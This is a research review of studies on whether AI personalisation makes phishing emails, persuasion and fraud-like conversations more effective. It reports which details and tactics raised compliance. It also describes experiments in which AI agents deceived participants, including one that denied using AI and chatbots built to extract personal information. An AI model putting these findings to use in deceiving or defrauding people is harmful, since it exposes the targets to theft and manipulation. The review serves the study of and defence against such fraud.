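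Better writing may matter less than personalisation. *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a field experiment in a professional-services company, found no significant difference between emails written by GPT-4o and by its smaller, cheaper version. Once a message is fluent and plausible, further polish may not persuade many more people, so click rates needn't rise in step with the models' abilities. Some recipients never open the email, and others never follow links from strangers, however good the message is.

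### Newer trials

The company experiment also found that AI-personalised emails drew more clicks than generic ones, and more completed actions after the click. This supports the Braunschweig result in a different kind of workplace. However, the generic emails came from past campaigns, so changes in staff, training or season could have contributed to the difference.

In September 2026, KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* reported that AI-written messages had fooled people 28% of the time, compared with 21% for human-written ones, in a study by Francia, Hansen and their colleagues at Brigham Young University. The Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026) adds that participants ranked messages by how convincing they were, so "fooled" seems to mean something closer to an intention to click than an observed click. The study began about three years earlier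 and used GPT-4. Both the AI and human authors had personal information, so the study doesn't measure the effect of including it.

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues collected outsiders' ratings of 35 model-written emails, and the results are consistent with the field results. Emails that readers found more personal also tended to seem less suspicious, with a rank correlation of −0.49 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). But good writing alone might make an email seem both more personal and less suspicious.

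The newest experiment with observed clicks is small. *Artificial Scams* (Maroni, 2026), a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, tested a system that started with only an email address. Of the 28 students sent a personalised email, 8 clicked (29%). Of the 28 sent a generic one, 1 clicked (4%), though one of the generic emails never arrived.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but the students were not randomly assigned. Those in the personalised group came from courses on cybersecurity and machine learning and had filled in a form to take part. The others came from a list held by the university's IT department and received their email about three weeks later. Their generic message also had a different subject, a weakness the larger experiments share.

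Maroni then looked at which personalised emails had worked. The system had used the right name for 23 people, and all 8 clicks came from them. It had found a relevant topic for 14 people, of whom 7 clicked, compared with 1 of the 14 whose topic was generic or wrong. These comparisons involve very few people, and students whose interests are easy to find online may be more inclined to click anyway. Still, they suggest that an average click rate combines well-personalised emails with many that are not, and that better research on the recipients could raise it.

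Three students replied to their personalised emails, while nobody replied to the generic one. One recognised the phishing attempt, another pointed out a wrong name, and the third pointed out a wrong interest. The last two replies count as failures in a click rate, although such corrections can help a fraudster who writes back.

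## Does more personal detail make a message more convincing?

The evidence suggests that more personal detail makes a message more convincing up to a point, provided the details fit the recipient's life. When Francia and colleagues gave a model more facts about the same people, those people found its messages moderately more convincing. But in the Braunschweig field experiment, the people with the longest profiles were the least likely to click.

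### Four levels of workplace detail

The 180 US working adults in the survey supplied their own workplace details. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote eight messages for each person, two at each of the four levels. Participants read them in random order, rated from 0 to 100 how convincing each one was, and chose what they would do with it. The model failed to return four messages, which left 1,436 ratings.

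| Level | What the model received | Average rating | Said they would click | Click intention predicted for a person who starts at 31.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| 2 | Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% | 37.5% |
| 3 | Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% | 43.4% |
| 4 | Also coworker and shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% | 49.6% |

If the levels are treated as equal steps, each one added 2.40 points to the rating (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 3.51). The rise from Level 1 to Level 4 was modest, at about a quarter of the standard deviation of the ratings. It was also uneven, since adding job responsibilities left click intention unchanged and only Level 4 was clearly above Level 1 on that measure.

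The 28% rise in the odds of click intention per level comes from the same equal-steps analysis. At Level 1, 31.9% of responses were to open the link, or odds of 0.47. Multiplying those odds by 1.28 three times gives 0.98, or 49.6%, a rise of 18 percentage points. The share of people who said they would click rose by only 11 points.

The two figures differ partly because the odds ratio describes the change for one person, and people vary widely in how readily they click. Someone with a 5% chance of clicking at Level 1 would have about a 10% chance at Level 4, and someone with a 90% chance would rise to about 95%. The average across many such people rises less than the chance for someone in the middle of the range, so the observed percentages better indicate how a whole workforce might respond.

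People who would not click were also less likely to report a message when it contained more detail. Reporting in this group fell from 37% at Level 1 to 28% at Level 4, while deletion rose from 14% to 20%. As a share of all responses, reports fell from about 25% to 16%. If employees behaved this way at work, the security team would receive fewer reports of the most tailored messages.

### A few facts or one connection?

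Participants knew that every message was simulated phishing. They had also supplied the personal details themselves, which could bias the result in either direction. A fraudster's profile contains mistakes that participants' own details wouldn't, so the survey may overstate how much extra detail helps a fraudster. But a participant who typed in a coworker's name a few minutes earlier wouldn't be surprised to read it in a message. In a real inbox, the same name might seem to prove that the sender works there, an effect the survey would miss.

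The coworker's name, which the model received only at Level 4, may explain that level's lead. In 300 of the 358 Level 4 messages, the sender was a named person who mentioned the coworker, and 47.3% of these messages drew an intention to click. The published percentages imply that only 12 of the other 58 (21%) did, and that their average rating was about 57. Those 58 messages did no better than messages that mentioned only the workplace.

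All of Level 4's advantage therefore came from messages in which a named person mentioned someone the recipient knew. This fits the SpearSim experiment, where a richer profile seemed to help attackers partly by showing them whom to imitate. The evidence is only suggestive, however, because the 58 messages may have differed in other ways, such as being official notices.

### When a detail exposes the pretext

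Francia and colleagues also asked participants to explain their highest and lowest ratings. Participants mentioned personal relevance favourably 220 times and unfavourably 109 times, so in about a third of these comments, personal details made the message less credible.

Some details were wrong. One participant objected to a message about lesson plans because they didn't write any, and another's message mentioned an events team that their workplace didn't have. Participants had described their own jobs, so the model probably introduced these errors when it wrote the messages. Guessing that someone who works in a school writes lesson plans may be reasonable, but the recipient knows at once if the guess is wrong.

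Other details were too vague. Participants distrusted a message that mentioned a conference but gave few specifics about it. A reference to "the conference" makes the recipient wonder which one, while a generic notice about a full mailbox raises few questions of this kind.

A correct detail can also be out of place. Of the 62 comments about the means of communication, 58 were unfavourable. One person would have looked for a shared document in Microsoft Teams instead of following an emailed link, and another would have expected a telephone call. Greetings could be too formal or too friendly for a workplace. A public web page may name a project, but it rarely shows how its members talk to each other. Recipients can check a message by asking whether this colleague would normally send this request by email.

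Personal details also did not make people overlook the request in a message. More than three-quarters of the comments about the requested action were unfavourable, and many participants treated any request for a password or sensitive document as a warning sign.

The risk of a mistake grows with the number of details. If, for illustration, each detail independently had a 95% chance of being right, a message with one detail would have a 5% chance of containing an error, and a message with six would have a 26% chance. Real errors are not independent, because nearly every detail in a profile of the wrong person will be wrong. Another detail helps the fraudster only if it adds more plausibility than risk.

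*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested how a mismatch affects persuasion by deliberately tailoring some messages to the wrong person. The messages were social-media posts that asked for donations to cancer charities. Some addressed the reader's own age group, gender, politics and religiosity, some addressed no particular group, and others addressed the opposite kind of person. For example, a young left-wing atheist might see an appeal meant for older religious conservatives. Participants could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities.

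In the first experiment, with 658 people, accurately tailored posts raised no more in donations than generic ones, and wrongly tailored posts raised less. In the second, with 642 people, accurately tailored posts raised an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for wrongly tailored ones.

The ratings of model-written posts were more consistent. In the second experiment, readers gave wrongly tailored posts 4.55 out of 7 for persuasiveness, generic posts 4.94 and accurately tailored posts 4.93. In both experiments, readers rated poorly matched posts lower than generic ones but did not rate well-matched posts higher. The penalty could well be larger in fraud, because a mistake about the target's job would probably mean that a supposed colleague is an impostor, whereas a charity can misjudge its audience and still be genuine.

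### Why did people with the richest profiles click least?

In Braunschweig, Czybik and colleagues divided the people who received model-written personalised emails into three groups by profile length, measured in tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). The 600 people with public information who received generic emails came in equal numbers from the three groups.

| Profile length | Clicked on a personalised email | Clicked on a generic email | Difference |
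|---|---|---|---|
| Short (up to 476 tokens) | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 7.2 points |
| Medium (477 to 656 tokens) | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 5.4 points |
| Long (over 656 tokens) | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 0.9 points |

All percentages are shares of messages delivered. Personalisation seems to have had almost no effect on people with long profiles, even though the models had the most material about them.

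Czybik and colleagues attribute this to dilution. They think a model with plenty of material paraphrases it and strays from the subject, so fewer concrete facts reach the email. To test this, they compared the vocabulary at each step. Profiles shared less of the source material's wording when there was more of it. They also scored the overlap between the 15 most frequent words in each profile and those in the resulting email, from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (all the same). The score was 0.1 or lower for 70% of the emails based on long profiles, 62% for medium profiles and 65% for short ones.

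These differences are small compared with a halving of the click rate. By another of their measures, the opposite may even be true, with emails reusing more words from long profiles than from short ones. The typical email reused 17% of the tokens in a long profile and 18% of those in a shorter one, but the smaller percentage can easily be more words because the profile is longer. Word counts are also a poor guide to whether an email contained the one fact that mattered to its recipient. The researchers recorded clicks anonymously to protect staff, so they could not check whether emails that kept more of a profile drew more clicks.

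A second explanation is that people with long profiles are more cautious, perhaps because they are senior staff who receive more fraudulent email or because they know how much of their information is public. But cautious people should also click less on generic emails, and the click rate on those was 5.5% for people with long profiles, compared with 6.0% for the other two groups combined. This counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because it rests on ten clicks. The data are compatible with a true click rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.9 times that of the other groups.

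This comparison would not detect a narrower kind of caution. Academics with long public profiles probably receive many unsolicited invitations to conferences and collaborations, and may have learned to ignore them. Most of the personalised emails were of this kind, while the generic ones concerned a password and a survey. These academics would also quickly notice a shallow description of their own research. General caution is the least likely of these explanations, but the experiment can't distinguish dilution from weariness with academic invitations.

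The field experiment's result is compatible with the survey's. Francia and colleagues varied the amount of detail for the same person, so differences between people could not have produced the survey's trend. Czybik and colleagues compared different people, whose jobs and habits differed as well as their profiles. The studies also used very different amounts of detail. The survey's most detailed level was a few short answers, while even a "short" profile in the Braunschweig experiment could run to several hundred words. The most detailed messages in the survey may therefore have drawn on less material than many of the least detailed ones in the field experiment.

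Both results would make sense if the first few relevant facts accounted for most of the persuasive effect and further details added little. To test this, researchers would have to write to people with equally rich public profiles, randomly vary how much of each profile the model receives, and count real clicks.

### Does personal data make AI more persuasive?

Researchers who study how AI changes opinions have tested the effect of personal data more directly, by having the same model argue with and without it. Such tests were rare until recently. Only one of the studies reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly used personalisation.

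In the best-known experiment of this kind, 900 people each spent about ten minutes debating either another person or GPT-4 on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*). In half the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

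When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when they debated a human who didn't have them. But that comparison changes both the debater and the information. Isolating the effect of the personal facts requires comparing GPT-4 with and without them.

GPT-4's odds of persuading people were 48.7% higher with personal facts than without, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher, so the facts may have helped considerably or not at all. The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that finding in September 2026 because of a calculation error (*Author Correction*, 2026). Human opponents who received the same facts did no better than those who did not.

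*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect more precisely, using a much larger set of experiments in which 76,977 people in the UK talked to one of 19 models about political issues. Without personal data, the conversations moved opinions by an average of 8.5 points on a 100-point scale. Personal data added 0.43 points, with an interval of 0.22 to 0.64.

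Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using the data. They added the participant's initial opinion, and the reasons for it, to the model's instructions. They trained models on conversations labelled with opinions and demographic facts. They also trained a second model to pick the reply that would best persuade that participant. None added more than one point in any experiment. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive.

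Salvi and colleagues could not have detected an effect as small as 0.43 points, so their result is compatible with this one. The UK experiments are strong evidence that personal data makes a model's political arguments only slightly more persuasive.

Without a suitable comparison group, a study can suggest that personalisation makes messages more persuasive when it may not. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes four experiments by Lin and colleagues on political persuasion. In the first three, every participant received tailored answers, and a later analysis identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. In the fourth, some participants received untailored answers, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

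Yazan and colleagues then tested personal framing on a subject nobody had an opinion about. They asked 407 people whether an invented city should set aside money for the risks of a new flood barrier, as experts recommended. An AI assistant argued against the experts, using the same arguments for everyone. For some participants, it explained the arguments through analogies with their work, studies or hobbies, and told them it was doing so. The assistant was less persuasive with these analogies than with plain explanations. A warm tone also made it less persuasive, but an assistant that used both was about as persuasive as one that used neither. People's budget decisions did not differ detectably between the versions.

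One possible reason is that a person's hobby has no bearing on a flood barrier. The analogy takes up attention without giving the person a better reason to agree, and the announcement makes the tailoring obvious. Mentioning a hobby in a phishing message might similarly add nothing to a request for a password.

*Sensed but Not Told* (2026), however, cites research in which messages tailored to people's personalities or values did better than generic ones. According to Yazan and colleagues, the psychologists Teeny and Matz argue that tailoring to demographic facts fails when people don't consider those facts important to who they are. If so, Salvi and colleagues may have given GPT-4 the wrong six facts. But the UK experiments included people's own reasons for their opinions, which should have been more useful than their age, and the gain was still small.

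Personal data may also contribute less to closeness than repeated contact does. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the model used summaries of earlier conversations, another used answers to a long questionnaire, and a third used no personal information. Repeated contact had more effect than personalisation on how close people felt to the model and how competent and useful they found it. The personalised versions did change how people shared information and sought advice.

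### Changing a mind and passing as routine

The finding from the political experiments that personal details hardly matter may not apply to fraud, because changing someone's opinion and getting them to act are different tasks. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in experiments with 14,779 people in the UK. Conversations with a model raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The versions of the conversation that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get a signature.

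The comparison involved only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, so it can't rule out a moderate link between changing opinions and prompting action. It also didn't test personal data. But it does show that a technique's effect on opinions is a poor predictor of its effect on behaviour. The signatures came disproportionately from people who already supported the cause, so they needed prompting to act more than they needed persuading.

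A phishing message usually relies on something the target already believes. For example, a choir treasurer named Helen already believes that the choir should pay for its hall. A fraudster who sends her a false invoice only has to make it look like the ones she normally pays. The useful details are the name of the hall and the usual date of the bill. Her age and politics might help someone choose an argument about taxes, but they are almost useless here.

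Personal facts therefore serve different purposes in arguments and fraudulent requests. In an argument, they help the persuader choose among reasons, but a good reason often works on many kinds of people. This may be why the UK models gained so little from knowing whom they were addressing. In a fraudulent request, personal facts help the sender answer the recipient's unspoken questions about who is writing, why now and why to them. A generic message can answer those questions only for people who happen to be in the situation it assumes.

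Mistakes about the recipient also have different consequences in fraud and political persuasion. A political argument that suits someone else may still contain a sound point, and the listener loses nothing by considering it. But an invoice from a hall the choir has never used gives Helen a reason to distrust the rest of the message. Correct personal facts could therefore help a fraudster more than a political campaigner, though errors could also do the fraudster more harm.

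This account explains the results, but no experiment described here has tested it directly. A direct test would add one detail to the same request, either the hall or a race the treasurer ran last spring. If fit with routine is what matters, only the hall should raise compliance.

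## What changes when the approach is a conversation?

In a conversation, a fraudster can ask for details that the sender of a personalised email has to find beforehand. An agent could therefore succeed without researching its target, in which case its success rate wouldn't show how much public details help.

This limits what the existing experiments can show. In the longest experiment that imitated a fraud, about 10 of 22 people installed an app that an agent recommended, and about 4 installed one that a person recommended. But the agent began with no profiles of the participants and knew only what they told it.

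### A week of messages from a person and an agent

Gressel and colleagues tested whether an agent could carry out the trust-building stage of romance-baiting, which they call the Line. They recruited people mainly from a university community for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. For seven days, each participant exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. Participants believed that both partners were people, but one was an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. It had a memory of earlier days and a persona with a job and a past, and it could write first when a conversation went quiet. The human partners had similar personas and followed the same general plan, and all the conversations stayed platonic.

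At the end of the week, participants rated each partner on several established trust questionnaires. The agent's combined score was higher (p = 0.007), meaning a difference at least this large would arise about seven times in a thousand if people trusted both partners equally. Evidence of a difference was strongest for emotional trust, such as feeling able to confide in the partner (p = 0.004), and for a sense of connection (p = 0.020). The agent also scored higher on keeping promises (p = 0.076) and on a scale of trust in online communication (p = 0.085), but chance could more easily explain those differences.

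On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The published compliance rates are 46% for the agent and 18% for the human, or about 10 and 4 of the 22 participants. The difference is six people, or 27 percentage points.

Everyone received both requests, so the strength of this evidence depends on how many people installed both apps. Gressel and colleagues call the difference in compliance significant but report only percentages, and that number can't be worked out from them. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the agent's, six people complied only with the agent and nobody complied only with the human. An exact test for paired answers then gives p = 0.03. If nobody installed both, ten people complied only with the agent and four only with the human, and p rises to 0.18. The evidence that people trusted the agent more is stronger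 than the evidence that they complied with it more.

### Other reasons for the agent's lead

Of the 32 people who enrolled, 10 withdrew before the end, for lack of time or interest. If all 10 are counted as not complying, the rates fall to 31% for the agent and 13% for the human. Each withdrawal removed the same person from both sides of the comparison, which avoids the false difference that could easily arise in a trial with two separate groups if more people left one group than the other. The withdrawals could still have favoured the agent if some of those who left had found its constant show of interest tiresome.

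A bigger problem is that the agent recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, each with its own pretext. Someone who never plays puzzles might refuse a puzzle app from anybody. If the researchers had randomly varied which partner recommended which app, they could have separated the appeal of the app from the influence of the partner. The agent had also mentioned its app two days before it asked the participant to try it.

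The human partners were also beginners, with six hours of training over two days, and took part as one of their university duties. Gressel and colleagues point out that real operators have months of practice and work under threat, so the partners' results probably understate what a criminal group can do. The experiment shows that an agent can outdo briefly trained staff, but an experienced fraudster might have done better than both.

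Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the agent, at least twice as many as to the human. One described it as "a very good listener, interested in everything I had to say". More contact may have produced more trust, or people may have written more to the partner they already preferred. In the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, repeated contact affected closeness more than stored personal information did, which makes it plausible that contact produced the trust. Gressel and colleagues never ran the agent without its memory, so we can't tell from their result how much remembering people's answers contributed.

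The compliance rates also don't measure how many people would obey a stranger. Both partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, so participants had some reason to think the app was safe. Participants had also agreed to talk every day, whereas most people can ignore a stranger's first message. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending money.

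Some participants briefly suspected the agent, usually because it seemed to know so much. One asked whether it was using AI to write its answers and believed its denial. Others accepted its excuse that it was forgetful when it forgot their name or introduced itself twice. Yet when the researchers revealed that one partner had been a machine, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it, against 11 expected from guessing. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since people reinterpret small oddities once they know the answer. The result also means that the two partners differed in ways people could recognise, though during the week participants had no reason to compare them to work out which was a machine.

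### What people tell a chatbot that asks

A fraudster who has no personal details about a target must get them from the target. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) measured how readily people reveal such details to chatbots. They randomly assigned 502 people to 12 chatbots, one for each combination of four strategies and three models, so about 125 people encountered each strategy. Participants knew they were talking to a chatbot and could choose any topic, but they did not know that the researchers were counting the personal facts they revealed.

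The benign chatbot had no instructions to collect personal information. The direct one asked for it openly. The user-benefit chatbot helped with the person's request before asking. The reciprocal one did the same, but it also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

| Strategy | Personal facts obtained | People confirmed to have given false details |
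|---|---|---|
| Benign | Almost none | 3 |
| Direct | Most, level with user-benefit | 16 |
| User-benefit | Most, level with direct | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Fewer than direct, more than benign | 4 |

The last column comes from a check on participants' honesty. The researchers tried to compare the answers of 70 participants who admitted giving false details with the records of Prolific, which had recruited them. They could check 41 and confirmed that 40 had given false details. The chatbots using the three information-seeking strategies asked for details about equally often, so participants had similar opportunities to lie to each. The benign chatbot seldom asked, which partly explains its low number.

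The direct and user-benefit chatbots obtained significantly more facts than the reciprocal chatbot. The paper still calls the reciprocal one the most effective, which is right by measures other than quantity. It drew "less but more truthful data", and people considered it less of a privacy risk. They trusted it about as much as the benign chatbot, and they were no more likely to report having lied to it.

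The total for the direct chatbot also includes false answers, because the software that counted personal facts did not check whether they were true. Users sometimes gave this chatbot a false name or only a vague location. Zhan and colleagues don't report how many true facts each strategy obtained per conversation, so it is unclear which would give a fraudster more usable information. But a false name is worse than no name for a fraudster who plans to use it in a later message. Discomfort also matters if the fraudster hopes to stay in contact. People expressed discomfort in 33.6% of conversations with the direct chatbot and 19% of those with the user-benefit one. Nobody reported feeling uncomfortable with the reciprocal chatbot, although a few found its stories artificial.

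These results are also limited evidence against the idea that disclosure invites disclosure. The reciprocal chatbot followed the same steps as the user-benefit one and added sympathy, stories and reassurance, yet it obtained fewer facts. If sharing stories made people feel obliged to reveal more in return, it should have obtained more. Instead, people's comfort and honesty changed. This isn't a full test of the idea, because the stories were about other people and participants were told they came from a machine. A stranger who confided their own divorce might make people feel more obliged. The experiment also can't show which of the three additions mattered.

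The user-benefit strategy made little difference compared with asking directly, probably because the two chatbots behaved alike. In 54.1% of cases, the direct chatbot helped with the person's request before asking for information, even though nobody had instructed it to.

### Is it the conversation or the asking?

Zhan and colleagues also tried a web form that invited people to share personal details before using the chatbot, in return for a more personalised experience. Of the people who saw the form, 24% disclosed something, compared with more than 90% of those who used a chatbot that sought information. Only 6% completed every item on the form, while more than 80% of the chatbot users responded to every request. People also gave fuller and more personal answers in conversation than on the form.

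That gap is large, but the form and the chatbots differed in more than style. People could skip the optional form and lose very little, whereas the conversation was the task they were paid to do, and it gave them many chances to mention a personal fact. People talked just as freely to the benign chatbot but disclosed almost nothing, so conversation alone was not enough to get people to reveal personal details. The chatbot had to ask for them, and people found it easier to answer one question at a time from a chatbot that was helping them than to fill in a form.

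People most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, followed by their gender, nationality and job title. They disclosed their health or income less often. A search of public pages might find much of this information, so asking a few questions can replace some of the research that a personalised email requires.

Timing and relevance affected how people took the questions. One participant wanted advice about changing jobs and expected questions about skills, but the chatbot asked for a name and an age. Another had talked openly about siblings and childhood memories, then became uneasy when the chatbot suddenly asked for contact details. A personal question that can pass as concern at one moment can seem like data collection at another. A correct detail can also seem out of place in an email, but an agent in a conversation can respond to the person's reaction and adjust.

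*Power of Words* found a similar tolerance for intrusive questions when they seemed useful. Participants rated the chatbot highly for trust and empathy, and said it needed the answers to its questions to give good advice. However, the lowest disclosure rate was about an eighth of the highest.

Zhan and colleagues also found that Llama 3 70B, the largest of their three models, obtained more facts than either smaller one. People were more likely to feel that it asked for too much, partly because it put several questions in one message, but they did not consider it riskier or trust it less. The smallest, Mistral 7B, often stopped asking questions after two or three exchanges and only answered the user. All three models date from 2024 or earlier. A current model would be much less likely to stray from its task, so these results probably understate how much a persistent agent can collect.

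### Phone calls

Spoken conversation leaves less time to think, and it is hard to verify a caller's identity during the call. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) tested an automated system for vishing (phishing by voice) that combined GPT-4 Turbo with speech recognition and a synthetic voice. Each of 240 participants played a secretary at an invented company and answered three calls. Two of the callers wanted ordinary public information. The other tried to obtain the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's login details or the secretary's social security number, all fictitious. Participants did not know that the callers were automated.

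In total, 124 of the 240 people (52%) disclosed the sensitive information. Based on the published reasons for failure, the caller obtained the executive's number from 49 of 80 people, the social security number from 40 of 80, and the login details from 35 of 80. People may have guarded their own credentials more carefully than a colleague's number, but the caller also played a different role in each case, which may explain part of the difference.

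Figueiredo and colleagues deliberately varied the warning they gave each group. The first group of 60 heard only that they should behave professionally, and 46 of them (77%) disclosed the information. The last group heard that the company had already suffered social engineering by phone and that employees were responsible for protecting its information, and 20 of 60 (33%) disclosed it. The researchers ran the groups one after another instead of assigning people at random, but differences in recruitment would not easily explain a fall of 43 percentage points.

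These compliance rates are a poor guide to behaviour in real offices. Participants risked nothing by giving away an invented password, and those in the first group may have thought that a good secretary answers questions. The warnings told participants how the researchers expected a careful secretary to behave. Even so, a third of the last group complied after a clear warning, which suggests that people can know the rule and still fail to recognise when it applies.

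Longer calls were slightly less successful, but this doesn't show that keeping a caller talking protects anyone. The automated caller hung up once it succeeded, so people who hesitated had longer calls than those who complied quickly. Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that extra time gives people more chances to notice a deception, which would be surprising given the romance-baiting cases, in which weeks of contact build trust.

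The calls did not test personalisation either, because the caller knew only each participant's name. A believable role, such as an IT specialist from the same company, was enough to obtain secrets in this role-play. Voice quality is another influence that has little to do with personal details. About 68% of participants judged the interaction realistic, and the caller succeeded more often with those who did. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) examines how people perceive synthetic voices in phone-scam scenarios. A convincing voice might make a caller who has personal details more effective, or it might make those details unnecessary.

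### Victims played by a model

Experiments with people are slow, and ethical limits keep the stakes low. Kumarage and colleagues avoided both problems by having language models play both sides in a simulation called SE-VSim, which produced 900 malicious conversations and 450 harmless ones. In the malicious conversations, the attacker posed as a recruiter, journalist or funder to get personal details, financial information or intellectual property. The researchers gave each simulated victim a personality based on the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

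Two people and GPT-4o-mini independently rated each malicious conversation as unsuccessful, partially successful or highly successful. An attack could count as a success if the victim gave up information or came to trust the attacker enough to be exploited later. The three raters agreed well (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.796, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

High agreeableness and high conscientiousness were associated with highly successful attacks. Kumarage and colleagues compare these patterns with research on people and avoid firm causal claims. The agreeableness result matches earlier findings that agreeable people tend to go along with requests. The conscientiousness result is harder to use as support. The paper first cites research in which people low in conscientiousness are more vulnerable because they are less careful, then explains its opposite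 result by citing research in which conscientious people follow rules and instructions. If earlier research can fit either outcome, agreement with it is weak evidence that the simulation is realistic.

The method is also somewhat circular. A model that plays an "agreeable" person draws on descriptions of agreeable people in its training text, including the psychology that the researchers then use for comparison. The simulation may therefore reproduce common beliefs about personality, whether or not those beliefs predict who falls for fraud. The good agreement between raters doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that they interpreted the conversations the same way.

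Simulated victims also have no reason to leave the conversation, because they have no savings to lose or embarrassment to avoid. Each conversation ran for a fixed ten turns, whereas a real person may stop replying after the first message, go to dinner or ask a colleague about it. A success rate among simulated victims therefore can't be converted into a rate among people.

Researchers can also use the simulation to generate many labelled conversations without deceiving anyone, see which tactics a model uses, and test whether a program can detect them. They can change one trait while keeping the attacker's role and aim the same, then use the result to choose which hypotheses to test on people. Although the paper's title refers to "personalized attacks", the researchers varied the victim's personality, not the attacker's knowledge of the victim.

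### Would a profile help an agent that can ask?

Neither the studies by Gressel, Zhan and Kumarage and their colleagues nor the experiment with phone calls compares an agent that holds a profile from public sources with the same agent without one. A short search of recent papers found no fraud-like experiment that makes this comparison, in text or by voice.

The closest test is *On the Feasibility of Using MultiModal LLMs to Execute AR Social Engineering* (Bi, Ye and colleagues, 2025), in which 60 people talked face to face in settings such as coffee shops, taking turns as deceiver and target. The deceiver had no help in one version, and in another wore augmented-reality glasses connected to a model that supplied information about the target. The full version added an agent that suggested what to say, using a better organised profile drawn from the target's social media. Of the participants,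 46.7% called their experience of the glasses-and-model version "very good", and 76.7% said this of the full version. Opinions of the unassisted conversation were more mixed.

The middle version already included a partial profile, and the full version improved both the profile and the conversational strategy. No version had the agent without the profile, so the ratings can't show what the personal details added. Enjoying a conversation also doesn't mean someone will comply with a request. Participants said what they would do afterwards only for the full version, and 93.3% said they would definitely or probably open a photo link from the other person. There are no such answers for the unassisted version, so people might be as willing to open a link from anyone they have just enjoyed meeting. The reported growth in trust is also hard to interpret, because it compares the 26.7% who gave the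 highest rating beforehand with the 76.7% who gave either of the two highest afterwards.

In *Social-HUMINT*, Casoria and Romano (2026) tested a system that read the public LinkedIn and Facebook pages of 14 cybersecurity professionals and predicted how each would rank different ways of being approached. The system held no conversations with them. It identified a person's first choice about 52% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Its rankings were closest to people's own on questions about communication style (0.54, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship), followed by career (0.30) and interests (0.23).

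If that pattern holds more widely, an agent may learn more from public posts about how to talk to someone than about which hobby to mention. But random guessing is an easy standard to beat. If most professionals prefer a polite message in their own language, a system could predict that without reading anyone's profile. Casoria and Romano did not test this possibility, or whether people comply more when approached in the way they prefer. In October 2026 they still listed comparing tailored and non-tailored social engineering as possible future work.

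| Study | What the researchers varied | What the deceiver knew at the start | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gressel and colleagues | Human or agent as the partner | No public profile | Trust, and installing an app |
| Zhan and colleagues | Strategy for asking, and model | No public profile | Personal facts disclosed |
| Kumarage and colleagues | Simulated victim's personality, attacker's role and aim | No public profile | Rated success |
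| Figueiredo and colleagues | Strength of the warning | The person's name | Fictitious secrets disclosed |
| Bi and colleagues | Amount of technical help | From no help to a full profile | Ratings of the experience |

Research on opinions and decisions already includes experiments that randomly vary personalisation, which fraud research lacks. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave or withheld personal data in political conversations, and Yazan and colleagues did the same with analogies based on people's work and hobbies. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI argues for a particular ranking of companies. The researchers randomly switch style-based and context-based personalisation on or off while keeping the evidence about the companies the same. Participants in all three studies supply the personal information themselves, so to study fraud, these designs would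 need to use a profile from public sources instead, and add a request that resembles fraud.

A suitable trial could randomly assign people to one of three versions of the same agent: one with an accurate public profile of the person, one with someone else's profile, and one with no profile. Each version would make the same harmless request. The mismatched profile would show how much errors reduce compliance. If 20% of people complied with the agent that had no profile and 30% with the one that had an accurate profile, the researchers would need about 290 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Deceiving participants raises ethical problems, but an ethics board allowed Gressel and colleagues to do so on condition that they explained the deception afterwards and let people delete their data.

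How much a profile of the target appears to raise compliance could depend on when compliance is measured. A profile should help most at the beginning, when a stranger needs a reason to write and the target has no reason to reply. After several days of asking questions, an agent that started without a profile may know just as much. A trial that pays people to keep talking would therefore miss much of the benefit, because it guarantees the first reply, which a real fraudster would have to persuade the target to send.

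## How far do real fraudsters use this?

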